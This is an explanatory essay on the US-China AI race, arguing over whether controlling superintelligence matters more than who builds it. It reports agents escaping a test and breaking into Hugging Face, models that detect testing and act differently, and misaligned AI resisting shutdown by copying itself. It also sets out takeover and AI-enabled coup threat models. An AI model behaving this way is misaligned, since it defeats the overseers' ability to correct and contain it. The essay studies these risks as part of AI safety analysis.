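# Whether an AI arms race undermines safety, and whether control matters more than who builds superintelligence

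## The AI race, and the difference between control and ownership

The AI race is the competition among states and companies to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The main states are the United States and China, and most of the leading developers are companies from those two countries. Critics argue that the competition makes a catastrophe more likely because it leaves developers less time to make their systems safe. Much of the dispute is about whether the outcome would depend on people's ability to control the most powerful systems or on who builds them.

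Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for a less capable system. Most of the definitions in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, describe AGI as a system that performs a wide range of valuable tasks at least as well as a person, with some autonomy. Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers intend. Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. Much of the race's urgency comes from the hope or fear that superintelligence would provide such a lead.

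### Control, ownership and political control

AI safety researchers use "control" as a technical term for the ability of the people responsible for a system to direct, correct and stop it. Ownership refers to which state, company or group builds and holds the system. An owner can lack control. In April 1986 the Soviet state was the undisputed owner of reactor 4 at Chernobyl and employed everyone on shift there, but when the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the reactor's power surged, and it exploded within seconds.

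A state could own a superintelligence in the same way, with the data centre on its soil and the passwords in its officials' hands, yet be unable to shut it down. An AI could also be harder to control than the reactor, which had no aims, because a misaligned system might try to keep its operators from stopping it, for instance by copying itself to computers elsewhere. Control and alignment are therefore separate protections. Operators can stop a controlled system even if it is misaligned, and a well-aligned system does what its developers intend even if they cannot stop it.

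Political control is about who gives a controlled system its orders and whom they answer to. Even if the shutdown button works and the system does what its operators tell it, the person giving the orders might be a president, a general, a chief executive or an engineer with the right password, and a court or parliament may or may not be able to overrule that person. Ownership does not determine who has political control, because a government can commandeer a private company's system in an emergency, and a small faction can capture a state-owned one. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would have complete technical control and answer to nobody. Political control still depends on technical control, since it requires a system that someone can direct.

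### Who is racing, and for what

NIST, the US government's standards agency, presents the work of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI tests American and Chinese models, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate the leading Chinese models and assess the state of international AI competition.

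In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) says Chinese developers have since made wide adoption central to their strategy. Most of them charge far less than foreign competitors and publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Widespread use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Luong writes for a commission that advises the US Congress, so this is an American reading of Chinese strategy.

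Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies at the frontier against a changing group of dozens in China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest American models, and the best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Several of these companies have stated aims beyond selling software. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed itself to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also worried about a late-stage race without time for safety precautions, and promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal.

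Trying to lead in AI inherently involves more conflict than trying to build AI that benefits humanity. Every country could share in the benefits, but a country can lead only while all the others are behind.

### The lead and the gap in computing power

The lead is the time, in months, that the second developer needs to reach the first one's current capability. In early December 2026, the best public estimate of the lead between the United States and China was about three months. Raschka (2026) compared models with public weights to proprietary ones on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

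The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a stronger open model appears. This kind of estimate measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which equals the true lead only if the follower keeps up the leader's pace. It also covers only public models, and companies may have stronger ones in private.

Tests from earlier in 2026 mostly showed longer gaps. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a Chinese model from June matched the overall capabilities of an OpenAI model from the previous December, a gap of six months, and the cyberattack skills of an American model from February. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, found leading open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten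 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of 14. The methods differ too much to establish a precise trend, but most of the evidence points to a shrinking gap. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in an interview for *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026).

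The size of the gap between Chinese and American models depends on the test. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent. CAISI also found a small gap on graduate-level science questions, where top scores are close to the maximum. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. But on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. If AI ever gives anyone a decisive advantage, it will more likely come from doing hard tasks like these than from answering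 exam questions.

The gap in computing power is far wider than the gap in capability. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, the dominant American chip designer. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

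China has so far been months behind despite a seven-to-one disadvantage in chips, partly because its developers have found ways around the shortage. They rent computing power abroad, and some use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Smuggling also helps, with Epoch AI's median estimate putting smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's total computing power through 2025. These routes are now under pressure. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The three-month figure could therefore be out of date by mid-2027. However, TIME reported that China's ready supply of energy could prove critical if it obtains more chips.

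### An arms race and a commercial race

The AI race consists of two simultaneous competitions with different stakes and remedies. In an arms race, states seek military and strategic power over one another, and each judges its security by what the other has. In a commercial race, companies compete for customers, investors and staff. A company that falls behind can go bankrupt or merge with a rival. A government can impose the same safety rules on every company within its borders, but no authority can impose them on both the United States and China.

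The commercial race feeds the arms race because the same models serve both. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two of the contributors to Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, unlike those of nuclear technology. Kimi K3 is a commercial product, yet in one of ten attempts it completed the whole simulated attack on the company network. British and American officials published their assessment a week after its release. A company that publishes weights also makes a security decision on behalf of everyone else, since nobody can recall them; AISI (2026) describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. Advances by Chinese companies had by July 2026 left American AI policy at a crossroads, as Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

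Governments in turn affect which companies can compete by funding research, buying models and deciding who may buy chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes how the US Commerce Department tightened access to chips in November 2026 while American developers were acting against Chinese rivals' methods. The department was pursuing national security and the companies were protecting their products, but both put similar pressure on Chinese developers. Companies can also point to foreign rivals when they argue against rules at home.

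### Two games: race or hold back

Game theory can help explain why two sides might race when both would prefer not to. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable, but it can be bad for everyone involved.

Two countries, A and B, can each race or hold back. In the tables, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

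| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back does not change this, because each side gains by breaking the promise, but a large enough penalty could.

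The second table shows an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each side now ranks mutual restraint above winning alone.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does best by holding back if B holds back, but still does better to race if B races. There are two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, and treat the payoffs as quantities rather than ranks. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is worth more when *p* is above one half. If being left behind is much worse, say −9 instead of 1, the threshold rises to eleven twelfths. Two countries that both want restraint can therefore still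 end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

The tables differ only in whether winning alone beats mutual restraint, and that depends largely on control. A government has reason to put winning first if it expects to control a superintelligence and gain a decisive strategic advantage from it, but not if it expects to lose control. Karl Mueller stresses, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Washington and Beijing could even be acting on different tables, each unsure which one the other is using.

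Some people think control decides the outcome, because a superintelligence nobody can stop would be as disastrous for its builder as for the builder's rivals. Others think ownership decides it, because they expect the builder to keep control and the builder's identity and values to shape everyone else's future. A third group denies that there is a race to win, because they see AI as a technology that spreads through economies over many years, without a moment when one country takes everything.

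## The case that control matters more than who builds it

People who put control first need not think that the United States and China would use a superintelligence equally well. Their argument is about a system that nobody can direct, and it has four steps:

1. A superintelligence would be more capable than its makers, so they could not count on outwitting or overpowering it.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue its makers' goals.
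3. An uncontrolled superintelligence would serve no flag, because its goals would not be those of the country or company that built it.
4. The winner and the loser of the race would therefore share one fate.

The conclusion holds only if loss of control is a worldwide disaster. A faulty system that crippled one country's power grid might help that country's rivals. But a system that could overpower every other state could also overpower the state that built it.

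Computers have often gone well past human skill soon after reaching it. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of the board game Go. AI took about a year to go from losing every match against even the weakest professionals to beating the strongest every time. Computers also have a hardware advantage, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.

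Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting its weights until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured reproduction but gave people a taste for sugar and fat. The taste was a good guide to nourishing food until people invented junk food. A misaligned system might resist correction because it is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they might not get another chance after the first serious failure of a superintelligence.

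Such a system could harm people without being hostile. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared it to engineers who have nothing against ants but flood an anthill for a hydroelectric project.

MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon. Many researchers are less certain. Katja Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022 and reported the results in TIME the following year. Nearly half thought that AI as capable as people would carry at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

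The argument depends on how likely control is to fail. If failure is almost certain, who builds superintelligence makes no difference. The builder still matters if control is uncertain, and a country then has to weigh how much racing improves its chance of winning against how much it reduces the chance of control.

### How the argument developed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be hard to control and could take over the world to accomplish its goals. He also warned that if several projects are close to success and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, each may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

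*Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's discussion of collaboration, argues that the winner has a large stake in its own safety precautions, because a team that destroys the world while trying to take it over has won nothing. A purely selfish team would therefore often accept a lower chance of winning in return for a more valuable prize. If precautions only slowed a team down, no team would take any, even without rivals.

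Grace used a similar point in 2023 to reject the comparison with an arms race. One side can at least in theory win an ordinary arms race, she wrote, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She instead compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. One person is tempted to sprint because someone else might sprint anyway, and more clumsily, but if the ice breaks, they all fall in.

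Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give the most uncompromising version of the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page of the book's online supplement, they deny that a developer's good intentions would help: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." They consider AI developers worse placed than the operators at Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and safety manuals, though they neglected the manuals. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to write a comparable manual.

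*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the argument to international relations. Scholars in that field call world politics anarchic because no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could put itself at the top of a new hierarchy, but if it lost control of its superintelligence, the AI could end up there instead. Each country therefore has a selfish reason to help its rivals with safety. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War by sharing information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

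### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Advocates of such a project expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, which they think the United States must not let China get. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that expectation and argues that it makes the race self-defeating. The paper also assumes that governments are rational and well informed and care most about their own survival. On these assumptions, a system powerful enough to be worth racing for could also provoke a war, escape control and undermine liberal democracy.

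Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it increased military power suddenly and defeated nuclear deterrence. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere before it went too far, and a weaker country whose nuclear deterrent still worked could threaten to destroy the winner's cities.

A nuclear-armed rival that expected all this would see the project as a threat to its survival. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written about using AI to give democracies lasting military superiority, an "eternal 1991". Katzke and Futerman think such language gives China and Russia good reason to worry. China might attack American data centres and chip factories before the system was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which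 players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

China might not attack if it did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. Secrecy might also prevent an attack, but a rival could notice the project's energy use, construction sites and the movements of its researchers. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

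Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its builder a decisive military advantage, losing control of it is both more dangerous and more likely, though they do not estimate the probability. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be an extreme danger to its own builder if it escaped. The advantage also depends on capabilities growing too fast for rivals to respond, perhaps because AI has automated AI research. Safety researchers would have just as little time to respond, and methods that had worked on one system might fail on a far more capable one.

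A country that avoided war and kept technical control of a superintelligence could still lose political control to the small group in charge of it. That group would have the same overwhelming advantage at home as abroad. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, expresses doubt that Congress could oversee such a group or that the courts could enforce rulings against it.

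Technical control makes this last danger worse, because soldiers may refuse to take part in a coup but a fully obedient AI system would not. Katzke and Futerman want superintelligence to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. However, operators have less control over a system that can refuse their orders. Deciding which orders it should refuse would take public debate, which a secret crash programme does not allow.

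The winner has to avoid all of these dangers, so its overall odds can be poor even if its odds of avoiding each one are fairly good. For example, using invented numbers, a country with an 80 percent chance of avoiding war, an 80 percent chance of then keeping control and an 80 percent chance of then preserving its democracy would have only about a 51 percent chance of doing all three.

The trap is strongest as a reply to people who want to race because they expect total military superiority. It is weaker against a government that wants a general lead in technology, and Katzke and Futerman agree that such a government need not race to superintelligence. The danger of war is also hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence, and find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with the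 other over research that looks harmless. They add that a government might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

### Against Racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue on broader grounds that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. A country is racing, in their sense, when the goal of reaching AGI first drives most of its decisions about AI. They define AGI more strictly than most, as a system at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive domain.

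Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing as resting on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not brings a decisive strategic advantage; national security depends on who gets that advantage; and somebody else is racing for it or soon will be. They begin by granting all four, and argue that racing would still be a bad idea.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. Only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI, would disappear if every system did what its developers intended, though advocates of racing often treat alignment as the one safety problem that has to be solved. A small group could still use an aligned system to seize power, and a frightened rival could start a preventive war. Rapid disruptions could accumulate until society broke down, or competition could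 push people to hand more and more decisions to machines until they no longer ran anything. Some of these dangers could arise long after the first AGI is built, so finishing first would not be enough to make a country safe.

Laws, treaties and institutions could help with many of these problems, but they take time however fast the technology moves. Racing also makes technical safety work less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares how capable a developer's AI is with how capable an AI the developer can handle safely. The developer has to stop before the AI passes that safe level. Tests can warn that it is close, but the warning does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

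Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they make less progress on safety by the time any given level of capability arrives. This is their reply to the common objection that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, which needs powerful models both to study and to use as research assistants. The reply works even if better models make researchers more productive, as long as slower development gives them more time with those same models.

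Winning the race may also bring less advantage than it seems. A narrow lead might not give a country a decisive strategic advantage, and a wide lead is hard to keep because a rival could steal the model's weights or sabotage the project. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies were generally at level two or three in 2025, and only level five would keep out a determined great power. AI that rapidly improved itself could still create a wide lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage from such a system only if it could control it.

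Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case in a series of payoff tables that starts as a prisoner's dilemma and ends as an assurance game. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so they cannot show how much extra danger a better chance of winning is worth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

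### A break-even calculation

According to Grace, whether rushing is worthwhile depends on several things, including how much safety a slower pace adds and whether coming second is a small loss or a major disaster. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these two trade off.

Suppose a country values its own controlled superintelligence at 100, a rival's controlled superintelligence at *v*, and loss of control at 0. One of the two countries will build the system. If the first country does not race, it has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the winner has a 90 percent chance of keeping control. Racing raises the country's chance of winning to 80 percent but changes the chance of control to *c*, whoever wins. The expected values are:

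- without racing, 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × *v*)
- with racing, *c* × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × *v*)

Racing therefore pays if *c* is greater than 0.9 × (50 + 0.5*v*) / (80 + 0.2*v*).

| Value of a rival's controlled system (*v*) | Expected value without racing | Racing pays only if the chance of control stays above |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 81 | about 84% |
| 40 | 63 | about 72% |
| 0 | 45 | about 56% |
| −50 | 22.5 | about 32% |

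In the row where *v* is 40, racing is worth 70.4 if it lowers the chance of control from 90 to 80 percent, compared with 63 for not racing. If it lowers the chance to 65 percent, racing is worth only 57.2. A country that sees a rival's victory as almost as good as its own can give up about six percentage points of control before racing becomes the worse choice, while a country that sees that victory as much worse than losing control can give up 58.

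These thresholds are proportional to the starting chance of control. When *v* is 40, racing is the better choice if it preserves at least about four-fifths of that chance, whether the chance starts at 90 percent or at 10. So pessimism about control is not enough reason for one country to slow down when the other is sure to build the system anyway. It is a much better reason for nobody to build it, as Yudkowsky and Soares want.

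The calculation makes racing look better than it is in two ways. First, it assumes that the rival does not speed up in response. If both countries race and the odds return to 50-50, each has a lower chance of control and no better chance of victory, so both end up worse off for every value of *v* in the table. Second, it values the country's own victory at the full 100, although Katzke and Futerman warn that victory could lead to dictatorship at home. If that danger reduces the value of winning to 80, the threshold when *v* is 40 rises from 72 to 75 percent.

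### Where the argument fails

Racing becomes much more attractive if a rival's victory is as bad as loss of control. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and expects a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese military dominance as bad as losing control. Building the system carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and waiting carries 20 percent, so a government that cares only about national survival would build it.

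In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the slogan "Better dead than Red" from Cold War debates about nuclear weapons. They fear that similar reasoning could lead officials in an AI race to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view about the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

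The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is compatible with Compton's view because it allows the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence to exceed the largest possible gain from winning. That seems right if loss of control means extinction, since life under a foreign power would have to be very bad to be as bad as death for the losing country's citizens. Their leaders might judge differently, since they could lose power and perhaps their lives under foreign rule too.

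The argument also fails if speed does not affect control. If the chance of control stays at 90 percent however fast countries move, racing makes sense for any country that prefers its own victory to its rival's. *Superintelligence 28* records a related objection to Bostrom's account of the race from Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. He thought safety and capability might support each other, for instance if customers rewarded careful companies or if AI needed long and frequent contact with people to be useful. Competition might then even improve safety.

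But customers can reward only the safety they can see. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour as a result, so an unsafe system could appear safe. They also think AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. If they are right, a company under pressure has a reason to neglect safety and could do so without customers noticing.

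Finally, one builder may be much more likely than another to keep control. Suppose the rival has only a 50 percent chance of controlling its system, whether or not anyone races. When *v* is 40, racing is then worthwhile as long as the country's own chance of control stays above about 64 percent, instead of 72. In this case, who builds the system matters even to someone who cares only about control. But each side can believe it is the careful one.

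## The case that the owner decides the outcome

People who think the owner decides the outcome start by assuming that engineers can keep a superintelligence under its operators' control. Whoever gives it orders would then have more power than any government in history.

People who think the owner decides the outcome draw two opposite conclusions. Many American officials and AI executives think that democracies must build superintelligence first, because a dictatorship that did so might rule for ever. Others think that no small group in any country should control such a system. Dario Amodei argued for parts of both views during 2026, sometimes in the same essay.

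### Why democracies would want to win

Since 2024, American advocates of an all-out national effort have made a military argument based on their expectation that superintelligence will fit decades of weapons research into a few years. A country one or two years ahead could then find and disable its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers and shoot down any remaining missiles, so nuclear deterrence would no longer protect the rival. They compare this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with stealth aircraft and guided weapons beat one of the world's largest armies in about 100 hours of ground fighting. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

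Other countries would worry less about such an advantage if they could trust its owner, so advocates also have to show what a dictatorship would do with it. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police officers and censors to carry out their orders, and some of these people eventually refuse, desert or join a revolt. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, argues that powerful AI could end this dependence by automating surveillance and repression. Its example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale that human officers could not achieve alone. Better AI would make these methods cheaper and harder to escape.

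Coups, uprisings and lost wars have ended many dictatorships. Machines that always obey would not join a coup or an uprising, and a country with total military superiority would not lose a war, so a dictatorship that had both might last indefinitely. Some people put such a dictatorship in the same class as extinction because it would also deprive later generations of their future. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Permanence is the least certain part of the argument, since rulers would still die, their heirs could fight over control of the machines, and a dictator might change course.

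Anthropic also makes a milder argument, that the countries that build the best systems will help set the rules and norms for using them, including whose security they protect. It wants elected governments to do that. This argument does not assume a permanent dictatorship or a decisive strategic advantage. On this view, the two sides compete continuously, with no finish line, over the intelligence of their models, adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability during the economic upheaval.

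Who owns an AI system could also affect how likely it is to stay under control. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what happens inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back, rather than being fixed, as in a dice roll. If a careful developer stopped, the danger would remain because less careful ones would carry on. Amodei had applied similar reasoning to China in September, warning that Chinese projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If those projects avoided a disaster, they could still use AI to dominate democracies militarily.

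Anthropic supports the comparison with figures from 2025. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

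The test of malicious requests measured which models would help a criminal, not whether their operators could stop them. American developers have also had serious failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. There is good evidence that Chinese models have had weaker safeguards against misuse, but much less evidence that American developers would be better at controlling a superintelligence.

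### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic wants democracies to win by a wide margin, and describes two versions of 2028 to explain why. In one, the United States has tightened its limits on chip exports and disrupted Chinese efforts to distil American models. American systems are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. Democracies use the lead to fix weaknesses in their computer networks and write the rules for advanced AI. Their superiority deters aggression and gives the United States bargaining power over China.

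In the other version, Washington has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than the United States does in its economy, military and hacking operations. Huawei and Alibaba data centres sell cheap AI services across much of the developing world.

Anthropic considers the close race in this scenario dangerous even though China has not won outright. Companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The United States leads by about three months, which puts it closer to this scenario than to the one Anthropic wants, at least in model quality.

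Anthropic mainly proposes restricting access to chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor within policymakers' power. Feith (2026) told senators that computing power would probably decide the competition, and that export controls were helping to push Chinese chips further behind American ones. A developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments to find more efficient methods, and use more copies of its best model as research assistants. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in chips to grow into a lasting lead.

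Tighter controls would also have to block workarounds. Chinese developers distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In one smuggling case that Anthropic cites, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. A bill to change that had passed the House by 369 votes to 22, but not the Senate, when Anthropic published its paper in May. Anthropic also cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

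Critics of export controls fear that scarcity will push China to make more of its own chips and use them more efficiently. Anthropic replies that the Chinese government was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, and that finding efficient methods itself takes a lot of computing power. The evidence so far is hard to interpret because the gap in models has narrowed while the gap in chips has stayed very wide. Loopholes in the controls may matter as much as Anthropic thinks, or an advantage in chips may produce a smaller lead than Anthropic expects.

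### Slowing down by the size of the lead

For years, Amodei saw little point in slowing AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that researchers could learn little about the dangers from the models of 2023, which could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent. Amodei had changed this view by September 2026 because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

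Amodei therefore supports pacing, first with outside evaluators inside each company, then through coordination among democracies, and eventually with authoritarian governments as well. But as Bauschard points out, democracies can slow down to work on safety only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects could pull ahead.

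At present, the United States could not slow down for long before China caught up. Suppose China keeps moving at full speed while the United States moves at half speed. A three-month lead would last six months, and an 18-month lead would last three years. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment. A lead of 12 to 24 months would allow for that delay, but a three-month lead would not. Amodei's plan combines pacing with export controls because anything that holds China back gives democracies more time.

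Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States has more room for safety and security work than its lead suggests. It has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, this might make the American company's research 1.9 times as fast. On these figures, the company could match its rival's pace with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. But Parrack also says the lead is illusory if a rival can steal a model's weights or the secrets behind it. Slowing to a rival's pace would give American companies time to improve their security.

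People who support slowing down disagree widely about how much time safety requires. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety legislation would add only 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training, reducing a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the lead could cover. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China. The United States would resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei's plan works only if developers can solve the safety problem in the time they have and actually use the lead to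 do so.

### The case against any small group

People who take the prospect of a controlled superintelligence just as seriously may fear whoever wins the race at home more than a rival abroad. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs many accomplices, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems personally loyal to them. Someone at an AI developer could train a system to be secretly loyal to them, and the system could pass this loyalty on to the successors it helped build. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else could.

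These dangers could arise in any country. Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to. An AI could also work out the most private details of citizens' lives from information that is already widely available. Someone could use these capabilities to seize power very quickly or in secret, before courts and legislators had time to react.

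If nobody can stop the people who command an obedient AI system, everyone else is in a similar position to people facing a misaligned system that nobody can stop, because they have no way to correct what happens to them. Some people therefore regard technical control without political accountability as a catastrophe in itself.

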